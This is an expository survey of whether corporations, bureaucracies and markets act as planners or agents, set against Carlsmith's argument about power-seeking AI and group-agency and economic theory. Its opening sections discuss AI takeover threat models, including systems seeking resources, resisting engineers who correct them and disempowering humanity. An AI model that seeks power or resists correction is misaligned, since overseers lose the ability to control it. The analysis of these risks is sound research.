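# Corporations, Bureaucracies and Markets as Planners without a Central Planner

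## The planning criterion and the comparison with corporations

Companies, government departments and markets can produce results that nobody inside them intended. A firm may come to dominate its trade, or a ministry may outlive the purpose its founders gave it, without anyone planning it. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have long asked how this happens, and whether it makes sense to say that the organization itself has goals. More recently the question has come up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers fear that advanced AI systems could take power away from humanity, and both they and their critics compare such systems to corporations, which are also powerful and artificial, are abler in some respects than any of their members, and may have aims that differ from those of the people around them.

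How good the comparison is depends on what counts as a dangerous AI system. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave an unusually explicit answer in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. The report lays out, premise by premise, the case that AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

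### Carlsmith's three properties and six premises

Carlsmith confined the argument to systems with three properties. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business and military strategy. It engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use these predictions in its plans. The planning criterion is the view that the AI systems of concern are those with all three properties.

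The second property matters most for the comparison with corporations, and Carlsmith defined it more loosely than the word "planning" might suggest. His model case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Such a person knows roughly which actions lead to which outcomes and chooses the actions whose outcomes rate well. A system qualifies if its behaviour is close enough to this that an observer can predict it by considering what the system is trying to achieve and what it takes to be true. It need not contain a formula for its goal, have simple or lasting goals, or plan all the time. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, qualifies as a planner, though it lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board. A thermostat, a forest fire and a ball rolling downhill do not qualify, because none of them uses a model of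 the world to pursue the outcome it causes. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not count as a planner unless it writes the plan to promote some objective. The definition also allows for planners whose parts do not plan, which bears on whether the criterion can apply to organizations.

Each of the six premises assumes that the earlier ones hold. The first is that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. The third is that it will be much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, yet still look attractive enough to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause damage that Carlsmith put at about a trillion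 dollars. The fifth is that some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. The sixth is that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. In April 2021 Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent, calling the first figure highly unstable. Because the first premise requires all three properties, the argument does not cover anything that lacks one of them, however much harm it does.

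### Why power-seeking calls for a planner

The thesis of instrumental convergence connects planning with danger. It holds that agents with very different goals tend to find the same means useful. Carlsmith adopts a list of such means that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up, building on Steve Omohundro: staying in existence, keeping one's goals from changing, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. A machine meant to cure a disease and one meant to corner the market in tin would both do better with more money and computing power, and neither can do its work if it is turned off.

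Carlsmith's thesis is that if a system with the three properties sometimes misbehaves because of a problem with its objectives, and the misbehaviour involves strategically aware planning, then by default one should expect it to sometimes seek power in ways its designers did not intend. He treats this as an empirical claim that could be false, for instance if training reliably produced systems that never consider such plans.

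Carlsmith's example of misbehaviour that stays within bounds is an AI system in charge of an electrical grid. The designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one in certain storms. The other town may suffer badly, but the system doesn't try to break into other computers for extra capacity or resist the engineers who come to correct it, so the damage cannot exceed what its existing control over the grid allows. For the flaw to turn into power-seeking, the system must be planning in pursuit of its faulty objective, more power must help with that objective, and the system's model must be good enough to show that it would. If the system isn't planning, the usefulness of power doesn't explain anything it does. Carlsmith makes the same point with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but is not trying to spread. He allows that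 pathogens and computer viruses come closer, since they are built to copy themselves, but says they still lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

Carlsmith's empirical example is weaker than his reasoning. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team was rewarded for touching the blocks and ramps, yet both learned to seize them, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. So control over resources was useful to agents with opposite goals. As Carlsmith notes, though, it is unclear how much planning to attribute to these players. They may have learned to hoard through a long run of trial and reward, with little foresight. If so, the experiment shows that something other than planning can produce behaviour that looks like a grab for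 resources. The study of firms and markets draws attention to this possibility, which is awkward for the planning criterion.

Instrumental convergence does not imply that every planner is ambitious. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, but most never try to found a billion-dollar company, because the attempt would demand too much of them for too small a chance of success. Carlsmith concludes that power-seeking in practice depends on an agent's capabilities and circumstances as well as its goals, and that laws, ethics and peers of similar strength restrain much of it.

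He sets corporations aside. In his report, he counts anything whose central parts are human agents, such as a nation, a company or a parent-teacher association, as "human", which he says need not mean harmless. He does this because human abilities limit such organizations, and human values guide them, in ways that would not apply to a corporation with no humans in it. This classification is based on what organizations consist of, so it leaves open whether they plan.

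### A bakery, an airliner and the price of coffee

"The corporation" in these debates stands for at least three different things, and it helps to have a plain example of each.

A bakery owner who wants to open a second shop might save for a year, look for premises and train one of her staff to manage the new branch. The staff carry out parts of the plan, some without knowing there is one, but only the owner has the whole plan in her head, so anyone who wants to predict what the bakery will do next should ask her. When an organization with a planner at the top like this seeks power, it does so because a person does. An army under a general or a start-up under a domineering founder works in much the same way, on a larger scale and with more friction.

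Charles Stross, a British science-fiction writer, used the Boeing 787 as an example in his 2019 talk *Artificial Intelligence* at the University of Edinburgh. The aircraft has around six million parts, and a consortium of suppliers makes it under Boeing's coordination. No engineer could design it alone, but Boeing has a process for designing, testing, building and maintaining it that does not depend on any one person. One group of engineers knows the wing, another knows the test schedule, and the purchasing department knows what the suppliers can deliver by March. Together, these pieces amount to a plan, and outsiders can predict a good deal of what the company does by assuming that it has one. A distributed planner is a system like this, in which plans and goals explain the behaviour of the whole although no part holds the whole plan. The 787 is an imperfect example because someone at the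 top decided that there should be such an aircraft, so the aim was central even if the means were dispersed. Cases in which nobody holds the aim either would be harder.

Suppose frost destroys part of the world's coffee crop. Roasters bid against each other for what is left, cafés raise their prices, some customers switch to tea, and farmers on another continent plant more bushes. The remaining coffee goes to those who will pay most for it, and supply begins to recover, much as if an official had drawn up a rationing scheme. But the people involved plan only for their own café or farm, and the market has no further plan, not even one divided among them. Markets can still shift power. If the large roasters have the reserves to survive the bad year and the small ones fail, the large ones end up with more of the trade, though perhaps they were only trying to survive. This is power gain, as distinct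 from power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep power because it helps with some further goal.

Real companies combine these cases. A large firm has a chief executive with intentions, departments that each know a fraction of the business, and rivals whose success or failure nobody controls. But evidence about one case is weak evidence about the others. We can learn little from a ruthless founder's career about whether a plan can exist in pieces spread across many people, and a market crash doesn't show that corporations have goals.

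### From Hobbes's artificial man to "slow AI"

The idea that groups of people form artificial beings is much older than computers. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by asking why we should not say that machines that move themselves by springs and wheels, as a watch does, have an artificial life. He called the state "but an artificial man", larger and stronger than a natural one and intended for the natural man's protection. He described the sovereign as its soul, so his state is closer to the bakery than to the coffee market. Stewart Kyd's later treatise on company law, published in 1793, defined a corporation as many individuals united into one body, which can act in several respects as an individual and does not die as its members do.

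The modern comparison between corporations and AI took shape within a few weeks at the end of 2017. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang responded to Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and destroys civilization to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that this AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its course of action is a good idea, and that we already live among "machines that demonstrate a complete lack of insight", namely corporations. He thought the people in charge of them presumably have insight, but that capitalism does not reward them for using it. That December, in *Dude, you broke the future!*, Stross (2018) told a congress of hackers in Leipzig that corporations are "very old, very slow AIs", and dated the invention of AI to somewhere between 1553 and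 1844.

Stross came closer to the language of AI risk than Chiang did. He took up the "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips because that is its only goal, and he applied instrumental convergence to companies by name. He argued that every firm needs revenue as a mammal needs to breathe, so firms with quite different purposes converge on making money and sometimes on bending the regulations that govern them. Stross does not separate the two mechanisms in this argument. Managers may understand that revenue serves the firm's purpose and plan accordingly, as Carlsmith's thesis requires. Or firms that neglect revenue may fail while others survive, whether or not anybody in them had thought about it. This second process is selection, in which firms, rules or practices spread because they survive. Stross then extended the argument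 from the single firm to car makers, oil companies, road builders and insurers taken together, an "ecosystem" in which around one and a quarter million traffic deaths a year are a side effect of selling cars. He used the same vocabulary for this group of industries as for a single firm.

In January 2018 the blogger Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He argued that fusion power plants resemble stars, yet nobody infers from this that there will never be fusion power plants. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI-risk concepts, gave what became the standard reply from people who worry about AI. It argues that companies beat individuals at work that many people can do side by side, but perform other tasks at about the level of a capable human or below it.

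### Alarm, reassurance and objection

People use the comparison in three ways. Stross uses it to raise alarm. He argues that if corporations are slow AIs and have already bent governments to their needs, faster AIs will be worse, because the law struggles to keep up even with the slow ones. Chiang only partly shares this alarm. He worries about Google, Facebook and Amazon, but thought the fear of superintelligent machines was sincere but mistaken.

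The economist Robin Hanson also finds the comparison reassuring. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argues that AI suppliers are for the most part large organizations that are themselves "superintelligent", since they can do thinking far beyond any individual, and that law and competition push them to keep their products civil. He expects the worst failures to resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which are harmful but usually leave the rest of the world intact. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) uses a similar comparison to test the usual argument for AI catastrophe, asking whether it would also count against corporations.

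The remaining use of the comparison is as an objection to the planning criterion itself, and it hardly depends on the likeness between a company and a machine. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote in March 2021, tells several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction although "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause". Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped him with the idea, explained "agent-agnostic" in a comment signed tkgilbert. He wrote that roles, such as producer and consumer, and the structure of the market explain the outcome better than what particular firms do. If such stories are possible, inspecting AI systems one at a time for dangerous plans could find nothing while the danger grew. Carlsmith knew of Critch's view that the field should concentrate on settings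 with many people and many AI systems, but disagreed. He said he would feel substantially better if researchers could just get individual systems to do what their designers intend.

A similar worry appears in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts. One anonymous participant was less concerned about a sudden takeoff by the first human-level AI than about many agents "optimizing jointly", with a division of labour and a speed that outstrip human control. This expert imagines AI systems that coordinate, which would make them a distributed planner like the makers of the airliner, whereas Critch's processes need no coordination towards a common goal, only many parties who each respond to the others, as the buyers and sellers of coffee do.

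## Philosophical theory: when a group is an agent in its own right

Whether the makers of an airliner form an agent, and whether the buyers and sellers of coffee could, depends on what an agent is. Most philosophers who argue about this either start from the account in Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) or attack it. List and Pettit first define agents in general, and List restated the definition in his article *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. An agent has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be, and motivational states, which encode how it would like them to be. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue what it wants, given what it believes. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen.

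This definition doesn't require a brain, consciousness or much intelligence. One of List and Pettit's examples is a robot that finds fallen bottles on a table and stands them up. The definition is closer to Carlsmith's agentic planning than to his full criterion for systems of concern, which also requires advanced capability and strategic awareness. A group could therefore be an agent in List and Pettit's sense and still fall outside Carlsmith's argument, as AlphaGo does.

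In a firm, the representational states might be the accounts and sales forecasts that its staff act on, and the motivational states might be the targets that its board has adopted. But a group needs more than a shared aim to be an agent. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They succeed, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. That would depend on what each of the strangers would have thought of. A corporation has procedures for deciding what to do when circumstances change, and they keep working when its staff are replaced. Pettit calls this purposive flexibility, and describes the procedures as a plan for making plans.

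List's main argument that group agents literally exist is that social scientists need them to explain behaviour. Economists explain what firms do by treating each one as a single agent that maximizes profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List argues that if our best theories of a subject need a certain kind of thing, we have a provisional reason to believe it exists, as we do with gravity. The argument covers only groups whose behaviour we can't otherwise make sense of, which excludes pedestrians who happen to be on the same street and workers on strike, who cooperate without forming a new agent. List also suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with people instead of electronics as the hardware. If so, Stross's description of corporations as slow AIs is close to literally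 true.

### Three judges and a contract

One might reply that a group's beliefs and goals are simply those of its members, added up. A puzzle about courts shows why adding them up can fail. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe three judges who are hearing a claim for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if the contract forbade a certain act and the defendant did it, and not otherwise. Suppose the judges disagree like this:

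| | Did the contract forbid the act? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, yet a majority accepts each of the two premises and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant loses if the court votes on the premises and draws the conclusion, but wins if the court votes on the conclusion directly. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit generalized it to any group that takes positions on connected questions, and called it the discursive dilemma.

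A court that wants consistent views has to give up one of the three majority positions. Two of the three judges support each position, so whichever one the court gives up, it ends with a view that most of its members reject. Pettit suggests a straw vote as one solution. The members vote on each question in turn, check the result against their earlier votes, and discuss which vote to overturn if there is a clash.

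The gap between the group and its members can be even wider if liability has a third condition, that the plaintiff sued in time, and each judge rejects a different one of the three. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, so a court that votes on the premises must find the defendant liable, although all three judges believe that the defendant is not.

Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. In 2002, List and Pettit considered procedures that accept any combination of consistent individual views, give every member equal weight, and settle each question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone. They proved that no such procedure always yields a complete and consistent set of group views when the questions include two propositions and their conjunction. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) compares this result with Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which establishes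 a similar impossibility for combining people's rankings of three or more alternatives.

The same thing can happen with plans. Suppose the bakery has become a chain with three directors. One wants to expand, thinks it will take a loan, and is willing to borrow. Another wants to expand but opposes borrowing, because she thinks the company can pay for it out of earnings. The third agrees that expansion would take a loan, and opposes both. By majority, the board wants to expand, believes this requires a loan, and refuses to take one. If it resolves this inconsistency by borrowing, the company will do something that two of its three directors oppose, and that no one would have predicted from asking them only about the loan.

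This shows that we cannot always infer a consistent group's aims from its members' opinions one question at a time. It does not show that the company has a goal alien to its directors, who supported the premises that led to the loan and can reverse the decision at the next meeting. Pettit himself says that the members remain ultimately in charge. The theorem also does not imply that the group will want to survive or grow, because it is about consistency between views, and a consistent group may have very modest aims.

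Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, doubts that the theorem establishes even that group agents exist. For Spiegel, it shows that a certain way of combining views has failed, and the natural response is to relax its conditions or to say that the members went along with some result anyway. Talk of a group mind may be convenient, as the laws of thermodynamics are for describing a gas, but the gas is still nothing more than its particles. Spiegel points out that List and Pettit call their own arguments epistemological, meaning that they rest on how hard it is to work out a group's attitudes from those of its members. This is a fair criticism of an argument about what exists, but it matters less to someone who wants to predict what a group will do, just as an engineer needs a boiler's temperature and pressure to predict whether it will burst, whatever the metaphysical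 status of those quantities.

### Corporate intentions, real or "as if"

Peter French argued in 1979 that corporations are agents because of how they make decisions. His argument, as summarized in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), is that every corporation has an internal decision structure. This structure has an organizational chart, which sets people's positions and levels of authority, and rules for what counts as a corporate decision. Together, the chart and the rules subordinate and combine the intentions and acts of individuals into a decision of the company.

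Suppose the bakery chain closes a branch. The area manager recommended it because she dislikes the landlord, the finance director signed because his bonus depends on costs, and the chair approved it to get the meeting over with. None of them acted to concentrate the business on city centres. But if the company has adopted that policy, and the closure went through the proper channels because it fitted the policy, French would allow us to redescribe their actions as the company closing the branch for that reason.

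The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez made the best-known objection. He argued in 1983 that acts originate in a corporation's members, never in the corporation itself. The corporation carries out its members' intentions, though it also shapes them. His *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003) distinguishes two kinds of intentionality, the property of being directed at some object or end. People have intrinsic intentionality, because each has a conscious mind in which beliefs and purposes literally reside. Organizations have only "as if" intentionality. Sometimes this is an analogy, as when we call a company nervous. At other times it is a decision to treat something as though it had intentions, which courts and regulators do all the time.

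Spiegel gives an example of that second kind. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a firm collected data on about 87 million Facebook users without their consent, the American consumer-protection authority fined Facebook about five billion dollars. The fine treats the company as a wrongdoer, but if it reduces profits, an employee who knew nothing may lose her job.

Velasquez and French disagreed mainly about blame. Whether anyone's conscious mind is involved may well matter for blame, but it matters much less for danger. Carlsmith's definition of a planner depends on whether goals and beliefs predict a system's behaviour, so a system with purely "as if" intentions could still count as one. The usual reply to Velasquez also appeals to prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that anything we can usefully and extensively predict by treating it as an agent is one. List thinks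 this goes too far, and takes successful prediction as evidence that something is an agent, not as what makes it one. On either view, we are justified in ascribing intentions to a company if doing so helps us predict what it will do.

The political philosopher Lars Moen argues in *Groups as fictional agents* (2023) that analysis at the level of individuals undermines the case for real group agents. In another paper, Moen says that List and Pettit overlook how members of a group act strategically towards one another. The court example shows how this can matter. Suppose the court votes on the premises, and Judge B, who thinks that the defendant didn't do the act, sees that the defendant is about to lose. B can prevent this by voting, insincerely, that the contract didn't forbid the act. That premise now fails by two votes to one, and the court finds for the defendant. The court now officially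 holds that the contract allowed the act, though two of the three judges still think the contract forbade it and no judge has changed their mind. Relying on the court's own "beliefs" would have misled us, because to foresee this outcome we would need to know what B wanted and how B expected the others to vote.

Moen's argument is strongest for small bodies whose members know one another and care about the outcome. It is weaker for a company of fifty thousand people, where an observer could hardly model every intrigue and most employees have little influence over the result. But it makes the reply to Velasquez an empirical claim, which may be true of some groups and not others.

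### A causal test of collective agency

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a way to check claims that a group is an agent. They ascribe collective agency to a group when viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour, whether or not its members share intentions or think about one another. The predictions must also hold when somebody intervenes, for example by changing what a member wants or how the surroundings respond to the group.

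To make this precise, they compare two causal models of the same situation. The detailed model contains each member's decision and the policy behind it. The coarse model replaces the members with a single decision-maker. In either model, a decision-maker is an agent if there is a utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) to which its policy is always a rational response. A rational response is usually a best response, meaning that no other policy would give a higher expected score, whatever the rest of the system is like.

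Two translations connect the models. One, written τ, turns what happens in the detailed model (V) into what happens in the coarse one (V\*). The other, written ω, turns an intervention on the members into an intervention on the coarse model. The coarse model is a valid summary if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V\* after ω(y)).

Changing something about the members and then summarizing what the group does must give the same probabilities as summarizing the change first and then letting the single agent respond. Something with no preferences between outcomes always makes a best response, so by this definition even a stone would be an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two situations.

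Their simplest example is an actor-critic system from machine learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and is scored on its accuracy. The actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Suppose one of two states is rewarded, and the first action leads there 20 percent of the time and the second 70 percent. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 and 0.7, and the actor takes the second action. If someone moves the reward to the other state, the predictions become 0.8 and 0.3, and the actor switches to the first. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choice both times, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it always would. The pair therefore pursues the reward, although neither part has it as its objective.

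Inspecting a system one part at a time can therefore miss incentives that the parts have only together. A standard method for finding incentives in diagrams of single agents suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state of the world. Together they do, because the state determines the reward.

Conversely, members can have a goal in common without forming an agent. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Each receives one point if both choose 0, two points if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. The players therefore fail the test as long as each only responds to what the other is doing, but they pass if each chooses assuming that the other will adapt.

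A larger example concerns countries. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five of them, with 1,000 citizens in all, each of whom had their own views on how much pollution the country should allow. They then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They used three ways of reaching a decision:

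| How each country decides | Prediction error, compared with ignoring the change |
|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, payments make it worthwhile to be truthful, and the country picks what is best for them in total | 95 percent lower |
| The country adopts the median vote | 89 percent lower |
| One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 9 percent higher |

The 95 percent figure was expected, because one can prove mathematically that the country behaves as an agent in that case. The median-vote result is more informative because nothing guaranteed it. Countries ruled by one person were the hardest to treat as agents, since each draw could bring in a ruler with different preferences. The failure might also reflect the difficulty of learning the right translation from data. These results come from a simulation with simple preferences, which Jørgensen and colleagues present as a proof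 of concept, so they provide little evidence about actual governments.

They also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if every member's policy is fixed and the coarse model meets two conditions. A policy is fixed if it would stay the same however the rest of the system worked. The coarse model must keep all the distinctions among the things the group responds to, and each intervention in it must correspond to an intervention on the members. These assumptions imply that the group's policy is fixed too.

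Suppose every clerk in a licensing office applies an unchanging rulebook. The clerks treat different applications differently, so the office does react to what comes in. But if the licences began to cause accidents, no clerk would decide differently, so the office wouldn't either, whereas an agent that wanted to avoid accidents would change its policy. The requirement about distinctions is needed because, if the coarse model lumped different applications together, a change in the mix of applicants could look like a change of policy. The result no longer applies if the office has a director who rewrites the rulebook when accidents rise.

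### Applying the accounts to a company, a state and a market

A company is the easiest of the three to count as an agent. It has records and forecasts, adopted aims, and procedures for pursuing those aims when conditions change. If a supplier goes bankrupt, the purchasing department finds another without having to improvise as the strangers on the beach would have. To apply the causal test, one could raise the price of flour and see whether the bakery chain adjusts its prices, recipes and orders as a single profit-seeking owner would. The chain might do so in its pricing but not in its investments, if those depend on which director is winning an argument that year. Whether a company is one agent can therefore vary with the kind of decision, even though the law treats it as one person throughout.

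With states, more depends on how they make decisions. Pettit counts them as group agents, and List holds that a group can be an agent even if its members deeply disagree, provided we still need to ascribe agency to the whole to explain what it does. The simulated countries suggest that this condition might fail when each new ruler brings new aims, in which case it may be better to study the ruler. If policy instead follows some stable combination of what the citizens want, an outsider can treat the state as a player with preferences.

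The two accounts differ on markets. On List and Pettit's account, the coffee market is not an agent, since it has no procedure for forming beliefs or goals and nobody speaks for it. Pettit also requires that the members of a group agent knowingly go along with it. They may do so reluctantly, like workers who take a job because the alternative is starvation, but they must foresee that they are contributing to what the group does. People in a market need not meet this condition, since someone who buys tea because coffee has become expensive may not know that there was a frost or that she is helping to ration the beans.

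Pettit's reason for this requirement is that people are not led to act for a group agent by something that works without their awareness. He offers this as an assumption about how we regard human action and does not argue for it at length. He accepts that ant colonies act like single agents although each ant responds more or less mechanically. A critic could say that prices guide shoppers in some of the ways that chemical signals guide ants.

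Jørgensen and colleagues do not require members to know what they are part of, and they mention a market of buyers and sellers as a team that may have neither a leader nor common objectives. An idealized market would even pass their test. Economics textbooks show that if nobody can influence the price alone, and everyone's gains can be measured in money, a market trades the amount a single planner would choose to maximize total gains. After a frost, for example, both would cut consumption by the same amount.

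But it is not clear how much this achieves. The planner's "goal" is only the sum of what the buyers and sellers want, and it changes whenever their wants do. Real coffee markets also have large roasters who can move the price, and bankruptcies that change who is taking part, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues model situations that have already settled down. As they point out, anything can count as an agent if we are free to choose its utility function after seeing what it does. A serious test would fix the goal in advance and then predict how the group responds to a disturbance it has not met before. A company's or state's budgets and declared policies at least suggest a goal to try. A market has no such documents, so the observer has to choose the goal and decide who belongs to the market.

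## Economic and organizational theory: results with and without a plan

Economists and organizational theorists have mostly asked how companies and markets get things done, rather than whether they are agents. Between the 1930s and the 1980s they described several mechanisms, some requiring a great deal of planning and others almost none. A hypothetical company makes them easier to compare.

Ardley makes water meters for towns and has a fifth of the market. Its finance office tries to earn a good return on spare cash, its legal office looks after patents and contracts, and its lobbying office tries to prevent regulations that would force Ardley to redesign its products. One year the government drafts an accuracy standard for meters, and the lobbyists persuade it to adopt one that Ardley's meters already meet. Smaller rivals have to pay for new designs and tests, and two run short of money.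 The finance office notices that they are cheap and buys them. Their patents pass to the legal office, which writes, as usual, to every firm that may be infringing them. One of those firms sells out to Ardley rather than fight a lawsuit. After ten years, Ardley sells two thirds of all water meters and can raise its prices without losing many customers, which is what economists mean by market power. Each office has done its own job, and none was trying to dominate the market.

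### Orders and offices

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why firms exist when prices can coordinate production without them. In the economic theory of the time, workers move to wherever they can earn more, but Coase pointed out that a worker moves from one department of a firm to another because he is ordered to. Another economist, D. H. Robertson, had described firms as "islands of conscious power in this ocean of unconscious co-operation".

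His answer was that using a market has costs. If Ardley hired its solderers afresh every morning, it would have to find out the going rate and agree on terms with each of them. An employment contract saves most of that trouble. The worker agrees, in return for pay, to follow instructions within certain limits, and the contract needs to state only those limits. This suits an employer who does not know what she will want done next March. A company of Coase's kind therefore has a planner, though her plan can be quite vague when she hires people to carry it out.

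On this account, a company grows until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying the same thing on the market or leaving it to another firm. Managers cope less well and make more mistakes as a company gets bigger, so one giant firm does not end up producing everything. Coase thought that enjoyment of giving orders could not be the main reason people set up firms, since people who enjoyed it would pay for the privilege, whereas most bosses earn money by it. He largely left aside power as a means to profit, though he quoted Frank Knight's view that the hope of monopoly profits gives firms a strong incentive to expand without limit. Coase also noted that companies can grow for reasons unrelated to ambition. A sales tax falls on trade between companies but not on transfers within one, so it would make companies larger even if the government wanted only revenue.

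Coase wrote as though one person, or a few, could direct a whole business. Herbert Simon, who studied how administrators make decisions, argued that nobody can take in enough information to do that, so organizations divide a large problem into parts that an office can manage. Richard Cyert and James March built a theory of the firm on similar ideas in the early 1960s. The political scientist Graham Allison (1968) applied the work of Simon, Cyert and March to governments in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He argued that an office responsible for part of a problem also needs some power to act on it, and that its staff come to see the world through their own job. American Air Force officers, for example, earn promotion through years of service to the Air Force's mission and spend their time with other flyers, so we can predict that the Air Force will keep looking for new manned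 bombers.

The goals of different offices often conflict, and Cyert and March held that organizations mostly live with the conflict. Each office has minimum demands, and managers attend to them one at a time as problems come up. At Ardley, the finance office wants to buy rivals and the legal office wants to avoid an investigation by the competition authority. Nobody works out the best balance between the two. When cash piles up, Ardley buys a company, and when the authority sends a worrying letter, Ardley stops buying for a year.

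Dividing a goal into tasks can therefore produce a result other than the goal. The engineers who worked on different parts of the Boeing 787 had tasks derived from the decision to build an aircraft, and the result was an aircraft. Ardley's managing director derived her three offices' tasks from the aim of running a sound company that made meters, but the company ended up controlling the trade. We can call Ardley a distributed planner in making meters, but that does not show that it planned to dominate the market.

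### Strategies that people recognize afterwards

Suppose a journalist writing a history of Ardley sees that the company raised the cost of staying in the trade, bought the firms that couldn't pay it, and used their patents against the remaining competitors. Each step set up the next, so she praises the managing director for a brilliant ten-year strategy.

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg argued in *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978) that people who recognize a strategy after the event too easily assume that somebody designed it beforehand. He proposed to define a strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions", which let researchers study both the patterns that managers had intended and those that had formed in spite of their intentions. One of his first studies followed Volkswagen from 1934 to 1974. Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, placed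 strategies on a continuum from deliberate ones, which leaders intend and carry out, to emergent ones, which are patterns that nobody intended. Many cases fall between the two, such as the "umbrella" strategy, in which leaders set boundaries and leave others to decide what to do within them.

Ardley's rise belongs near the emergent end, but that could change. The managing director might read the journalist's history, like it, and write the same steps into the next five-year plan. The lobbying, purchases and lawsuits would then be deliberate, though an outsider who watched only the purchases would notice no change. To find out whether a company is following a plan, one has to look at what its managers wrote and said at the time, or at what they do when the old steps stop working.

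### Prices and dispersed knowledge

Unlike Ardley's offices, buyers and sellers in a market have no common employer and often don't know that the others exist, yet they fit their actions together. Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) tries to explain how. Hayek was arguing against economists who thought that a central authority could plan an economy. He held that finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic if one mind knew every resource, production method and preference, but no mind ever does. One shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about a house that came up for sale this morning. They could not usefully send such facts to a planning office as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters.

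His example is tin. Suppose that a mine closes somewhere, or that someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. Tin becomes scarcer either way, and its price rises. Ardley's purchasing manager, who buys solder, doesn't need to know which happened. She sees a higher price and orders a solder with less tin in it. Other users also cut back on tin, which raises the demand for substitutes and their prices, so people who use those materials begin to economize too. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, although only a handful know why. Hayek thought it just conceivable that a single mind with all the information could have found the same solution. Economists later tested how well prices do this by having people trade in laboratories.

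Hayek described competition as "decentralized planning by many separate persons", since each of them looks ahead and chooses, but no plan covers tin as a whole. He called monopoly a halfway house between competition and central planning, because it hands the planning over to organized industries. Ardley moves the meter trade toward monopoly. Several companies used to plan separately, but after the takeovers one company makes most of the decisions, which shows that a process nobody planned can produce an organization able to plan.

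The argument is also limited on questions of power, because prices carry information about scarcity but not necessarily about who will later control a trade. A town that buys Ardley's meters because they are the cheapest this year cannot tell from the price that its money will help pay for Ardley's takeover of its last rival.

### Firms that survive

Hayek's buyers respond sensibly to what they know, but Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, asked how much order would remain if nobody did. He imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might praise their foresight, although they were simply lucky. If someone moves the petrol to another road, travellers stranded there can set off again, so the pattern of traffic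 changes although no traveller has changed course.

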